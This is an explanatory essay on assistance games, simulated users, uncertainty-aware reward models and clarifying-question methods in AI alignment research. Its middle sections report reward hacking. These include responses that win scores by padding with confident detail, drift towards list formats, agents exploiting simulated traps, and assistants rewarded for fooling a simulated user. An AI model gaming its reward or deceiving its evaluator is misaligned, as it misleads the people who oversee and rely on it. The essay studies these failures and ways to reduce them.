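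Assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero human models did worst when paired with other simulated people, and those trained with piKL generally did best. At least for this task, this is direct evidence against a near-rational human model, which is the usual choice in theoretical work on assistance games. piKL is still crude, because it assumes when looking ahead that the other player will do nothing. It therefore doesn't plan to teach the assistant in the way that Lazarski and Fisac describe.

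Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two imitation-based assistants, using piKL as the partner. One learned to predict the builder from 10,000 simulated games without blueprints, much as coding autocomplete learns from existing code. The other started from that network and learned to copy the human helper in the recordings, as in the supervised fine-tuning stage that precedes RLHF.

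| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete-style | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The gap is large, but it doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF, partly because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard for a judge to say whether stepping left was better than stepping up. The fine-tuned assistant learned to copy a helper from only nine recorded games, although they tried 540 training settings to find the best version. AssistanceZero was trained on about 8 million steps of simulated play.

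### Sixteen real people

The stronger evidence comes from a study with 16 participants. Each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were done alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order of these four varied to cancel out the effect of practice, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. None of the assistants, including the human one, had seen the houses before.

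Participants rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0, with 90% confidence intervals of ±0.3 to ±0.5. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, 5% level). Sixteen people is a small sample, but the difference in ratings between the two AI assistants is far too large for these margins to explain.

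Participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one game, it built the stone walls one block too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helped break the rest. This response follows from treating the player's action as evidence about the whole wall, so nobody had to program it separately.

### One probability per block

No computer could store a probability for each of 10^400 possible houses. AssistanceZero instead stores ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, 11,000 numbers in all, and treats the locations as independent at any given moment.

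To see what this loses, take a house of four blocks that the person wants either all red or all blue, with an 80% chance of red. The separate probabilities give each block an 80% chance of being red, which is correct. But together they also allow 14 mixed houses that nobody wants. If the assistant builds four red blocks:

| | Exact belief | Separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward at +1 or −1 per block | 2.4 | 2.4 |
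| Chance that the whole house is right | 80% | 41% |
| Chance that every block is wrong | 20% | 0.16% |

The expected reward is the same because the Minecraft reward is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the parts are independent. Each action concerns one location, so the search can score it using only that location's probabilities, without summing over all possible houses.

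Suppose the person gets 10 for a perfect house and nothing for an imperfect one, and the assistant could instead build a shed worth 5. The red house is worth 8 on average, but the assistant calculates 4.1 from the separate probabilities, so it builds the shed. The same error can also make an assistant reckless. If getting everything wrong at once would do serious harm, the separate probabilities understate the chance of that harm by a factor of 125.

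The loss differs from that in the earlier two-sensor example, where a factorised approximation made the spread of each weight too narrow. Here, training on the true blueprints pushes each block's own probability towards the right value, and only the links between blocks are missing.

AssistanceZero can still partly recover the links between blocks over time. When the person places a red block, the network processes the new history and can raise the probability of red everywhere at once. This also happens inside the search, so the assistant can predict that one action from the person will reveal the colour of the whole house. A system that kept the 11,000 probabilities and updated each one separately would learn about only one block. However, AssistanceZero can't score a step correctly when the step's reward depends on several uncertain parts of the house together.

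Most objectives outside the game have parts that depend on each other. For example, if one half of a program writes dates and the other half reads them, both halves must use the same format. A network could preserve these links by predicting the parts of an objective one at a time, each given the ones before it. The planner would then have to sample whole objectives to estimate a reward, instead of looking up a few numbers.

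### What the method needed

AssistanceZero shows that one can work with an explicit distribution over a high-dimensional space of objectives. An engineer can print out its belief and read it block by block. But its training relied on four things besides the human model, and some of them are much more available than others for broad human objectives.

After each training game, the network received the true blueprint as a label. No such label exists for a person's wider objectives. Researchers can simulate people and assign them objectives, but those labels describe the simulated people rather than real ones.

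The blueprints and the test houses also came from the same known collection. For chat requests, a company's logs are a fair substitute for such a collection, but they record what people have asked for, so they contain little information about preferences that nobody thought to mention.

Given the blueprint, a few lines of code compute the reward exactly. Some professional work comes close to this, such as programming tasks that come with tests. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest hiding some of the tests from the user, so that the assistant has a reason to look for bugs the user hasn't noticed. Nobody has a similar test for whether a medical decision or a change in working hours served someone well, and knowing that person's values would not provide one.

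Finally, the search needs a simulator to compute what happens next, and the simulator must be fast enough for training. The researchers' version of the game runs about a hundred times faster than Minecraft. Unlike programs and documents, the long-term effects of advice are not easy to simulate.

Usable versions of all four therefore exist for coding, but there are none that anyone could trust for the full range of human objectives. One response is to avoid inferring objectives. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, roughly how much their actions can influence what happens next. This requires no goal labels, but the assistant then lacks the posterior it would use to judge which of the person's options matter.

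### From houses to conversations

The direct follow-up in Minecraft has been modest. The company Gensyn released BlockAssist, an open-source demonstration that copies the AssistanceZero setup and learns from the player's own actions. In *Introducing BlockAssist*, Gensyn promised to extend the idea to other fields, but it now lists the program among products it no longer actively maintains.

Laidlaw and colleagues' larger ambition was to replace RLHF for language models. In their proposal, chat messages are the actions and the conversation so far is the state. θ is a written task description that only the human side sees. A language model, perhaps trained further on real chats, plays the human, and a second model judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. Because the judge knows the task, the assistant would earn no reward for fooling the simulated user.

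*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) noted a few months later that nobody had applied assistance games to modern language-model agents, and offered a version that tracks possible goals in words. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) seems to be the closest test of the training proposal. Suh, Raj and colleagues weren't trying to solve an assistance game, but their setup was nearly the same. They took intents from real conversations, hid them from the assistant, and let two judge models see both the intent and the conversation. They varied only the simulated user.

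One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user. The other was the same model, trained further on what real users had typed. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time.

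Testing the assistant only with the role-player it trained with would not have revealed the role-player's failure. With that partner, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the more realistic simulator, it scored 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. A larger and newer role-playing model brought no significant improvement, but a larger version of the realistic simulator did. In Minecraft, too, the assistants trained with unrealistic human models did worst with other partners.

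Suh and colleagues trained their assistant with a policy-gradient method, without an explicit belief or search, so their success is little evidence about whether AssistanceZero's belief and search would work for language. It does suggest that policy-gradient training can be enough when the assistant starts out competent, as a language model does and the PPO assistant in Minecraft did not. Participants chose writing tasks from a list and judged which response they liked better, and those judgments can't show whether this training makes an assistant less inclined to deceive.

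*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that small assistants rewarded by the simulated user did better on a benchmark of real requests than assistants rewarded by a separate judge, and needed much less computation to train. But when the simulated user gives the reward, an assistant can again be rewarded for fooling that user, which the separate judge was meant to prevent.

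The proposal also predicts that an assistant will learn to ask questions because the answers help it finish the task. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that trained on requests rewritten to be vague and learned to ask for clarification only when necessary. However, the agent was also rewarded for being proactive, so it didn't learn to ask purely because the answers helped it finish the task. Other methods covered in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reward useful questions directly, for instance by how much information each turn adds. In a cleaner test, the assistant would be rewarded only for finishing the task, and researchers would compare how often it asks questions about ambiguous and clear requests.

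## Does uncertainty in reward models stop over-optimisation?

Developers can use uncertainty about what people want without solving an assistance game. They can keep the usual RLHF training but replace the single reward model with an ensemble, or give it a Bayesian last layer, so that each output gets a range of plausible scores. Training can then lower the reward for outputs with a wide range. This is meant to prevent over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in which a system learns to produce outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

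### How a higher score can mean a worse answer

Developers fit a reward model to a limited number of human judgements, so some of its scores are wrong. Optimisation favours outputs with high scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. The errors therefore matter more than their average size suggests.

The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-N sampling, in which a system writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose ordinary responses have an average quality of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. But one response in a hundred uses a trick, such as padding the answer with confident detail. These responses have a true quality of −3 and get a score of 5. The response that the system keeps then has these averages:

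| N | Score | True quality | Chance that it uses the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.87 | 1.10 | 10% |
| 100 | 4.09 | −0.98 | 63% |
| 400 | 4.96 | −2.89 | 98% |

A little selection helps, because the trick is rare and the best ordinary response is better than the average one. With more selection, the trick almost always turns up, and it gets the highest score whenever it does. Judged by score alone, the responses would seem to improve steadily.

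Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive at that scale, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label training data for smaller proxy reward models, then optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed a curve of the form d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and optimising beyond that point lowers the gold score.

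The standard defence is to penalise distance from the original model. RLHF usually maximises:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

Here β is the weight on the KL penalty, not the reliability of a person's choices as in Boltzmann rationality. The penalty keeps the system's outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on. But it applies to every departure from the original model, including those that improve the answers. A penalty based on uncertainty could be more selective, if the uncertainty is high where the reward model is wrong.

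### The plus sign and the minus sign

For a known reward, the policy that maximises this objective is:

P(output) ∝ P_original(output) × exp(reward / β)

An uncertain reward for an output can be represented by a probability distribution over its possible values r. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives two formulas for the single number that should replace this distribution, and they differ only in their signs.

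Their Bayesian derivation borrows an idea from control theory, which is to treat good performance as an event that we can condition on:

1. Shift the rewards so that the highest possible one is 0, and define the probability that an output is "optimal" as exp(r/β).
2. Average this probability over the possible rewards, which gives E[exp(r/β)].
3. Take the original model as the prior and apply Bayes' rule. The new policy is proportional to P_original × E[exp(r/β)].
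4. Compare this with the formula for a known reward. The two match if the reward is β log E[exp(r/β)].

An exponential curves upwards, so a possible reward above the mean adds more to the average than one equally far below the mean takes away. The effective reward is therefore never below the mean, and extra uncertainty tends to raise it. Training on the effective reward would push the system towards outputs with uncertain scores.

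The answer depends on how step 1 defines success. If developers simply use the expected value of the uncertain reward in the RLHF objective, the spread makes no difference. But neither version is cautious, so making a reward model Bayesian does not on its own protect against over-optimisation.

The minus sign comes from robust optimisation, in which an adversary replaces the believed distribution p with another distribution Q to minimise the average reward plus a penalty of β × KL(Q ‖ p). The adversary's best choice is Q ∝ p × exp(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards. Substituting this Q into the objective gives an effective reward of −β log E[exp(−r/β)], which is never above the mean reward under p.

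If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the optimistic formula simplifies to the mean plus variance/(2β), and the pessimistic formula to the mean minus variance/(2β).

To see how much the choice matters, take an ensemble of ten reward models and a doubtful response. Eight members give it 2 and two give it −3. The alternative is a plain response that all ten score at 0.5, and the original model is equally likely to write either. With β = 1:

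| Rule | Effective reward of the doubtful response | How often the trained system writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1.78 | 78% |
| Mean | 1.00 | 62% |
| Pessimistic, assuming a normal distribution | −1.00 | 18% |
| Robust | −1.42 | 13% |
| Minimum | −3.00 | 3% |

Under the robust rule, the adversary raises the weight on the two low scores from 20% to 97%. The normal approximation uses the variance of the ten scores, which is 4. Hahami and colleagues estimate variance by dividing by nine instead of ten, which would make the approximation −1.22.

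### Which pessimistic rule to use

Researchers used several of these rules before anyone connected them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) compared three in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*: the mean of the ensemble, its minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the robust formula approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. For a normal distribution, the robust formula is the same as the variance rule.

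For the doubtful response, the robust formula and its normal approximation compare as follows:

| β | Robust | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | −3.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −19.00 |

At β = 1 the approximation isn't pessimistic enough, because the scores have a long tail on the low side that a normal distribution lacks. At β = 0.1 it is far too pessimistic, giving a reward of −19 when no member scored the response below −3. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a few members give too little information about the shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With five members, the estimate is typically off by about 71% of the true value, and with ten, by about 47%.

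Hahami and colleagues also offer a default for the multiple of the variance, 1/(2β), which developers would otherwise have to tune. The derivation arrives at this default only by using the same β for the KL penalty and for the adversary. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. The KL penalty's β determines how far the system may move from the original model, and the adversary's β determines how wrong the reward model might be. With a shared β, a developer who raised the KL penalty to make training more stable would also make the system less cautious about errors in the reward. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show that the default works better than tuning.

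These penalties also depend on how good the uncertainty estimates are. The variance rule uses the square of the spread, so an ensemble whose spread is half what it should be applies only a quarter of the right penalty. For the doubtful response, that would reduce the deduction from 2 to 0.5 and leave an effective reward of 0.5, the same as the plain alternative. Hahami and colleagues point to one cause of bad estimates in ordinary training data. If 51% of annotators prefer the winning response in one pair and 99% do in another, the usual method records both as a win. They suggest training on the annotators' degree of confidence instead.

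### When every member makes the same mistake

Suppose the doubtful response is really worth −3, but all ten members score it 2. The variance is zero, and every rule in the table returns 2. A different rule for combining the scores wouldn't help, because the scores would be the same if the response were worth 2.

Partial disagreement doesn't solve this either. If all ten members overrate long answers by 5 points, each rule's result for a long answer rises by exactly 5. The robust reward of the doubtful response rises from −1.42 to 3.58, and even the minimum rises from −3 to 2. The rules correct only for differences between the members, so they don't reduce an error that all the members share.

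Penalising disagreement within an ensemble of reward models removes outputs that only one or two models overrate, but leaves those that all of them overrate. Optimisation then makes these shared errors more common among the outputs it selects. How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on how often its models make different mistakes.

### Early experiments with ensembles

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from a single language model, varying the starting values of the last layer and the sample of human comparisons. They hoped to use disagreement between the models to choose which comparisons people should judge next, but this worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement was only weakly related to the models' errors. Gleave and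 Irving suggested that the models were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

Coste and colleagues got more encouraging results. They used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design and optimised against ensembles of five reward models, with both best-of-N sampling and PPO. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human inconsistency. With best-of-N sampling, the minimum and variance rules practically eliminated over-optimisation and improved the final gold score by up to 70% compared with a single reward model. With PPO, these rules always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

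These results show that disagreement between proxies can reveal errors they don't share. But a gold model is still a neural network trained on human judgements. If it overrates long answers and the proxies learn to do so too, longer answers will look like a real improvement in the experiment.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such shared errors. They compared ensembles of separately pretrained reward models with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles did best, as we would expect from Gleave and Irving's explanation. But neither eliminated reward hacking. For example, systems trained to be helpful drifted towards answering in lists, because all the ensemble members had learned to overrate that format.

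Pretraining each ensemble member separately is expensive, and it doesn't remove errors that come from the preference data. If annotators tend to prefer confident answers, every member will learn to score those answers higher, whichever pretraining run it started from. Adding independent members doesn't correct this bias, just as adding annotators who share it wouldn't.

*RewardUQ* (2026) later compared the common uncertainty methods on accuracy and calibration, noting that developers had adopted them without a thorough comparison. It found that the reward model's size and initialisation mattered most, and that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices. A developer who compares an ensemble built on one base model with a Bayesian layer built on another may therefore be measuring differences between the base models.

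### A Bayesian reward model

Duan and colleagues' reward model scores a response as a weighted sum of uncertain hidden factors and needs only one large network. Its Bayesian parts increased the training time of an 8-billion-parameter reward model by about 1%, from 11.70 to 11.86 hours.

The comparison included an ensemble that averaged the scores of three ordinary reward models. With 40,000 training comparisons and a base model of 2 billion parameters, a single ordinary model matched held-out preferences 68.8% of the time, the ensemble 69.9% and the Bayesian model 74.2%. The Bayesian model's scores were also less correlated with length. On hard examples where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for the ordinary model.

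Duan and colleagues tested over-optimisation by selecting the best of up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then scoring the selected responses with another reward model as the gold standard. On one of their two small base models, the ordinary reward model gave its chosen responses the highest scores of the methods shown, but the gold model gave them the lowest. The responses chosen by the Bayesian model kept their high gold scores as the number of responses to choose from grew.

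This is good evidence that the Bayesian model is harder to exploit, but weaker evidence that uncertainty is the reason. The model doesn't lower a reward when it is uncertain about it. It also keeps most factors close to zero, which discourages reliance on features such as length. A model with the same sparse factors but no probability distributions might do nearly as well, and comparing the two would separate the effect of sparsity from that of uncertainty.

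Duan and colleagues also used their reward model to train two language models of about 8 billion parameters with PPO. Each did better than its starting point on five of eight standard benchmarks and worse on three. Two experts then judged 50 pairs of responses, comparing one of the trained models with its starting point. One expert preferred the trained model in 26 pairs and the original in 21, while the other preferred it in 25 and the original in 10. Because the experts compared the model only with its starting point, their judgments show that the training helped somewhat, but not that it helped more than training with an ordinary reward model would have.

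### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does use uncertainty to reduce rewards directly. The agent has an ensemble of five value estimates and receives rewards from three simulated annotators. It chooses the action with the highest value of:

average estimated value / (1 + ensemble spread + annotator spread)

This formula uses the weights from the main experiments. For example, an action with an estimated value of 4 and a total spread of 1 gets a score of 2.

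In the main test, the agent moves around a small grid. The goal gives a reward of 10, and trap squares give an apparent reward of 4 although the true objective penalises them. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, an ordinary agent made about 4,290 trap visits in the last 100 episodes, and Singha's agent made 274, a reduction of 93.6%. On a smaller grid with one trap, merely calculating both kinds of uncertainty reduced trap visits per episode from 16.2 to 13.5. Discounting by the ensemble spread alone cut them to 4, and discounting by both kinds cut them to almost none.

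But the test made the traps easy to detect. Singha planted them and made one simulated annotator's judgements much noisier on exactly those squares, so disagreement between annotators marked the places to avoid. Real annotators may confidently agree that a bad answer is good. It is also unclear whether the agent succeeded at its real task. On the smallest grid its true return was −4.0, which is better than the ordinary agent's −19.8 but is also exactly what an agent would get by taking 40 steps at a penalty of 0.1 each and never reaching the goal. Its observed return of 9.1 suggests that it did reach the goal, which is hard to reconcile with the true return.

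The formula also has a problem with negative values. Dividing a negative number by something larger than 1 brings it closer to zero, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. An action with an estimated value of −3 and a spread of 2 scores −1, which ranks it above an action known to be worth −2. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score assumes positive values. The pessimistic formulas of Hahami and colleagues avoid this problem because they subtract a penalty whatever the sign of the reward.

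Singha also tested two simulated walking robots. In one task, ordinary agents reached a return of about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110, which Singha treats as the level for stable walking without exploiting the simulator. Singha sensibly based that level on a separate policy with a penalty on jerky movement. However, an agent that had learned less would also have a lower return, so confirming the result would require measuring directly how well the robots walked.

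### Unfamiliar outputs

Besides disagreement, another possible warning sign is how far a response lies from typical ones. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to compress each response into an internal representation that keeps only the information relevant to preferences. They then measure how far each new response's representation lies from those typical of the model before reinforcement learning. They use Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations while allowing for correlations between the dimensions.

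Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that showed reward hacking were consistently outliers by this measure. Miao and colleagues subtract a penalty for distance during training and prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective within the compressed representation. They also track the share of responses so unusual that they should occur less than 1% of the time under a normal distribution. If this share rises during training, developers can stop early.

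This method can catch an error that every member of an ensemble would share, if the hacked response is unusual. But it will miss an overrated response that looks ordinary. It also penalises good responses that differ from anything the original model would write, because distance from familiar data is evidence that a score may be unreliable, not that it is too high.

These experiments suggest that uncertainty can delay or reduce over-optimisation when the reward model's errors are partly reflected in its uncertainty estimates. They don't show that it stops over-optimisation, and the tests have been small. Duan and colleagues trained policies with about 8 billion parameters, mostly on single responses, and left multi-turn tasks and tool use to future work. A system that works for hours has far more ways to find an outcome that the reward model overrates, and people may be less able to judge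 the result.

### An agent that hands over to a mentor

A pessimistic reward can make a system avoid a doubtful action, but it doesn't give the system a way to find out whether the action is good. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent that can, at each step, either act for itself or let a mentor act. The mentor can be a person or an existing policy that people trust.

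The agent has a posterior over complete models of the world, which predict both what will happen and what reward will follow. It decides roughly as follows:

1. Rank the world-models by posterior probability, and keep the most probable ones until their total passes a chosen level.
2. For each plan, find the expected reward under the worst of these models.
3. Choose the plan whose worst case is best.
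4. If that worst case is poor compared with what the mentor would probably achieve, let the mentor act.

The chosen level sets how pessimistic the agent is. For example, the action in the off-switch game is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. At a level of 0.8, the agent keeps only the model in which the action is good, so it acts. At 0.95, it has to keep both models, so the action's worst case is −20 and the agent looks for a better plan or hands over control. An agent that averaged over both models would value the action at +7 and go ahead.

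Cohen and Hutter prove two results, both assuming that the true world is among the agent's models. First, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. Second, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as the designers like, never be the one to cause an event of a given type for the first time. The designers don't have to list the events in advance.

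The second result relies on a rich enough set of models. For every model in which some new event is harmless, there is another that makes identical predictions until the event happens and then predicts no reward ever again, so no earlier evidence can distinguish the two. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it keeps the second model in its set and so has a reason to avoid the event. Once the event has happened, perhaps because the mentor caused it, the agent can learn what follows.

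Nobody can build this agent in its general form. If its models include every computable world, no computer can calculate the posterior. If designers limit how long each model may take to run, the calculation becomes possible in principle, but the agent still has to compare plans for its whole future under an enormous number of worlds. A practical version would use a small set of learned models, which brings back the problem that they might all be wrong in the same way. The proofs would then not apply, because they require the true world to be in the set.

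### A distribution over scores is not a distribution over objectives

Most uncertain reward models have nothing like the mentor's role. In an assistance game, uncertainty matters because it can give the assistant a reason to ask, wait or watch. In RLHF, training usually reduces the uncertainty to one number per response before updating the policy, and that number doesn't indicate whether asking a question would help.

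Suppose the stationery robot can make only 90 paperclips or 90 staples, and asking a question first reduces the total value by 3. In one situation, the person is equally likely to prefer either item, and the batch she prefers is worth 72 to her and the other 18. In another, she either needs stationery badly or hardly needs it at all, so both batches are worth 72 or both are worth 18. In both situations, each batch has an equal chance of scoring 72 or 18, so every aggregation rule gives it the same effective reward. But asking raises the expected value from 45 to 69 in the first situation and lowers it from 45 to 42 in the second, where the two batches are equally good whatever she answers.

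To tell these situations apart, the robot needs information about how the scores of different actions vary together. An ensemble contains this information because each member is a complete reward function. The ensemble is therefore a small set of candidate objectives, much like a particle approximation. The information is lost only when developers combine the members' scores separately for each response.

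Some methods use the uncertainty to seek more evidence instead. Gleave and Irving tried to use it to choose informative comparisons, and Hahami and colleagues mention a 2026 method that sends a reward model's uncertain cases to a stronger language model. Favouring uncertain outputs can be useful here, because they are checked before the system relies on them. But these checks happen during training. Zhang and colleagues observe that, for agents, a single confidence score for a finished output doesn't settle whether to rely on existing knowledge, use a tool or ask a person.

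Disagreement between reward models may also fail to reflect uncertainty about what a particular user wants. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. With enough comparisons, every reward model in an ensemble will learn to score short answers about 0.85 higher, the difference that predicts a 70% preference. The models will barely disagree, so rules that penalise disagreement will apply almost no penalty. An assistant talking to a new user should still assume there is a 30% chance that she prefers long answers, and update that chance based on what she does. More data from other annotators would make the reward models more certain of the 0.85, but would give the assistant no further information about her.

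## Can language models do the inference themselves?

An assistant can learn about a new user by asking her, but it must first work out what she might want and whether a question is worth her time. Language models can already do much of this in words. Given a request, a model can list several things the user might mean, judge how well each fits the conversation, and predict how someone with each intent would answer a question. These outputs are rough versions of the candidate objectives, the Bayesian update and the human model in an assistance game. If they are good enough, the technique Shah found missing may already be available.

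*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds an assistant called REVOIR on this idea. The paper's game resembles the one that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for chat assistants, with θ written in ordinary language, but it can also penalize messages for the time the user spends reading and writing them.

### REVOIR step by step

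REVOIR is a program that calls an ordinary language model many times. In the version that answers questions, each turn goes like this:

1. The model proposes up to five things the user might mean. It can keep or drop the ones from the previous turn.
2. The model rates how consistent each intent is with everything the user has said, from 0 to 10. The program divides each rating by the total to get a weight.
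3. The model writes an answer based on the weighted intents, then rates how well that answer would serve each of them. The weighted average, less any cost, is the value of answering now.
4. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each one, it plays a user with each intent in turn and writes her reply.
5. After each imagined reply, the program updates the weights, and the model writes and rates a new answer. The average rating, less the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking.
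6. REVOIR asks the best question if that is worth more than answering now.

One of the test requests is for the name of the actor who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in 1947 and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for the original and 0.3 for the remake, the right name scores 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Naming Gwenn has an expected score of 0.7. Asking which film the user means has an expected score of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so REVOIR chooses the question. If the original had a weight of 0.95, REVOIR would name Gwenn without asking.

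Now suppose she can correct a wrong answer, which also reduces the value by 0.1. Naming Gwenn is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, more than asking, because she has to write a correction only three times in ten. Earlier methods generally assumed that the conversation ends with the assistant's answer, so they left this option out. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the largest weight.

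With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections at six of the seven word budgets tested. The total fell from 5.6 to 3.9 per conversation at the largest budget but rose from 1.9 to 2.2 at the smallest.

A common alternative, asking whichever question most reduces uncertainty, can lead to questions that don't affect the answer. If Gwenn had starred in both films, for example, asking which one the user meant would clarify her intent but leave the answer the same. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of REVOIR that rewards certainty for its own sake. At the largest budget, it asked 9.1 questions, compared with 5.6 for the standard version, and its answers were slightly worse.

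### Breakfasts and ambiguous questions

The clearest gains came from ADAPT, a benchmark in which a simulated robot makes breakfast for invented people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. These are the results for people the system had not met before:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Writes out its reasoning before each action | 36.8% | 2.4 |
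| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, complete profiles, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, complete profiles, with examples | 50.2% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows every preference | 65.5% | 0 |

Across all the people tested, the best version of REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned policy, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. REVOIR needed no training, but its prompt included the full preferences of twelve people. The 59% is for people who were among those twelve, so 56% is a better estimate of how REVOIR would do with someone new.

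Without those examples, REVOIR did no better than ordinary prompting when each candidate was a complete profile. It tracked only six of the 65,536 possible combinations of 16 yes-or-no preferences. Giving each preference its own probability covers every combination but ignores how the preferences are related. That matters little here, because the benchmark counts each preference separately, much as the Minecraft reward counts blocks.

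REVOIR stopped after about two questions, although there was no limit on their number and each carried a penalty of only 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. It estimated that another question would bring almost no benefit, yet a planner given every preference scored nearly ten points higher. Asking more questions might not have closed the whole gap, since the model that always asked did worse than REVOIR. But REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too early.

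Suppose a meeting could be on either of two days and in either of two rooms, with all four combinations equally likely. A correct booking is worth 10, a wrong one 0, and leaving the booking to the user 6. Each question subtracts 1. After one answer, the assistant would still have only an even chance of booking correctly, worth 5, so it would leave the booking to the user and get 6 − 1 = 5. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would therefore leave the booking to the user without asking anything, and get 6. If it asked about both the day and the room, it would get 10 − 2 = 8.

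On ambiguous factual questions, the gains were smaller. With Llama 3.1 8B, direct answers scored 0.49 out of 1, and a model that had seen the reference answer scored 0.62. REVOIR's best score was 0.55. An agent that wrote out its reasoning before each step scored 0.54 and processed about an eighth as much text.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, reasoned before each step. Without REVOIR, it asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers were substantially less accurate than REVOIR's. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers suggest that models use most of the extra reasoning to improve the answer and little of it to decide whether to ask a question.

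Asking fewer questions sometimes works better, though. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better with direct answers than with any of the interactive methods, as long as it was allowed more than minimal reasoning. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. Covering every meaning worked well because the scoring didn't penalize length. Someone listening while driving might have preferred a clarifying question to a long answer.

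### Ratings in place of probabilities

Bayes' rule needs the probability that a person with a given intent would write a particular message. Language models can compute the probability of a text, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid using it because it often depends on irrelevant details such as typos and length. Instead, they have the model rate how well the user's replies fit an intent, and they use that rating in place of the logarithm of the likelihood. A rating of 10 means the replies strongly fit the intent, 5 means they are neutral, and 0 means at least one reply contradicts it.

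The weights then depend on how the program converts the ratings. Suppose one intent gets 10 and four others get 5. Dividing by the total gives the first intent a weight of 33%. If the ratings were logarithms of likelihoods, and the intents were equally probable beforehand, its weight would be 97%. The question-answering version divides by the total, while the breakfast version with complete profiles uses an exponential conversion. REVOIR would predict that the user will correct its answer two times in three if the weight is 33%, but hardly ever if it is 97%. The ratings don't show which conversion is right, so developers would have to check the weights against what real users meant.

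The ratings also leave out the prior. Two meanings that fit the conversation equally well get equal weights, even if 99 out of 100 users have the first one in mind. A meaning's frequency among users affects only whether the model lists it.

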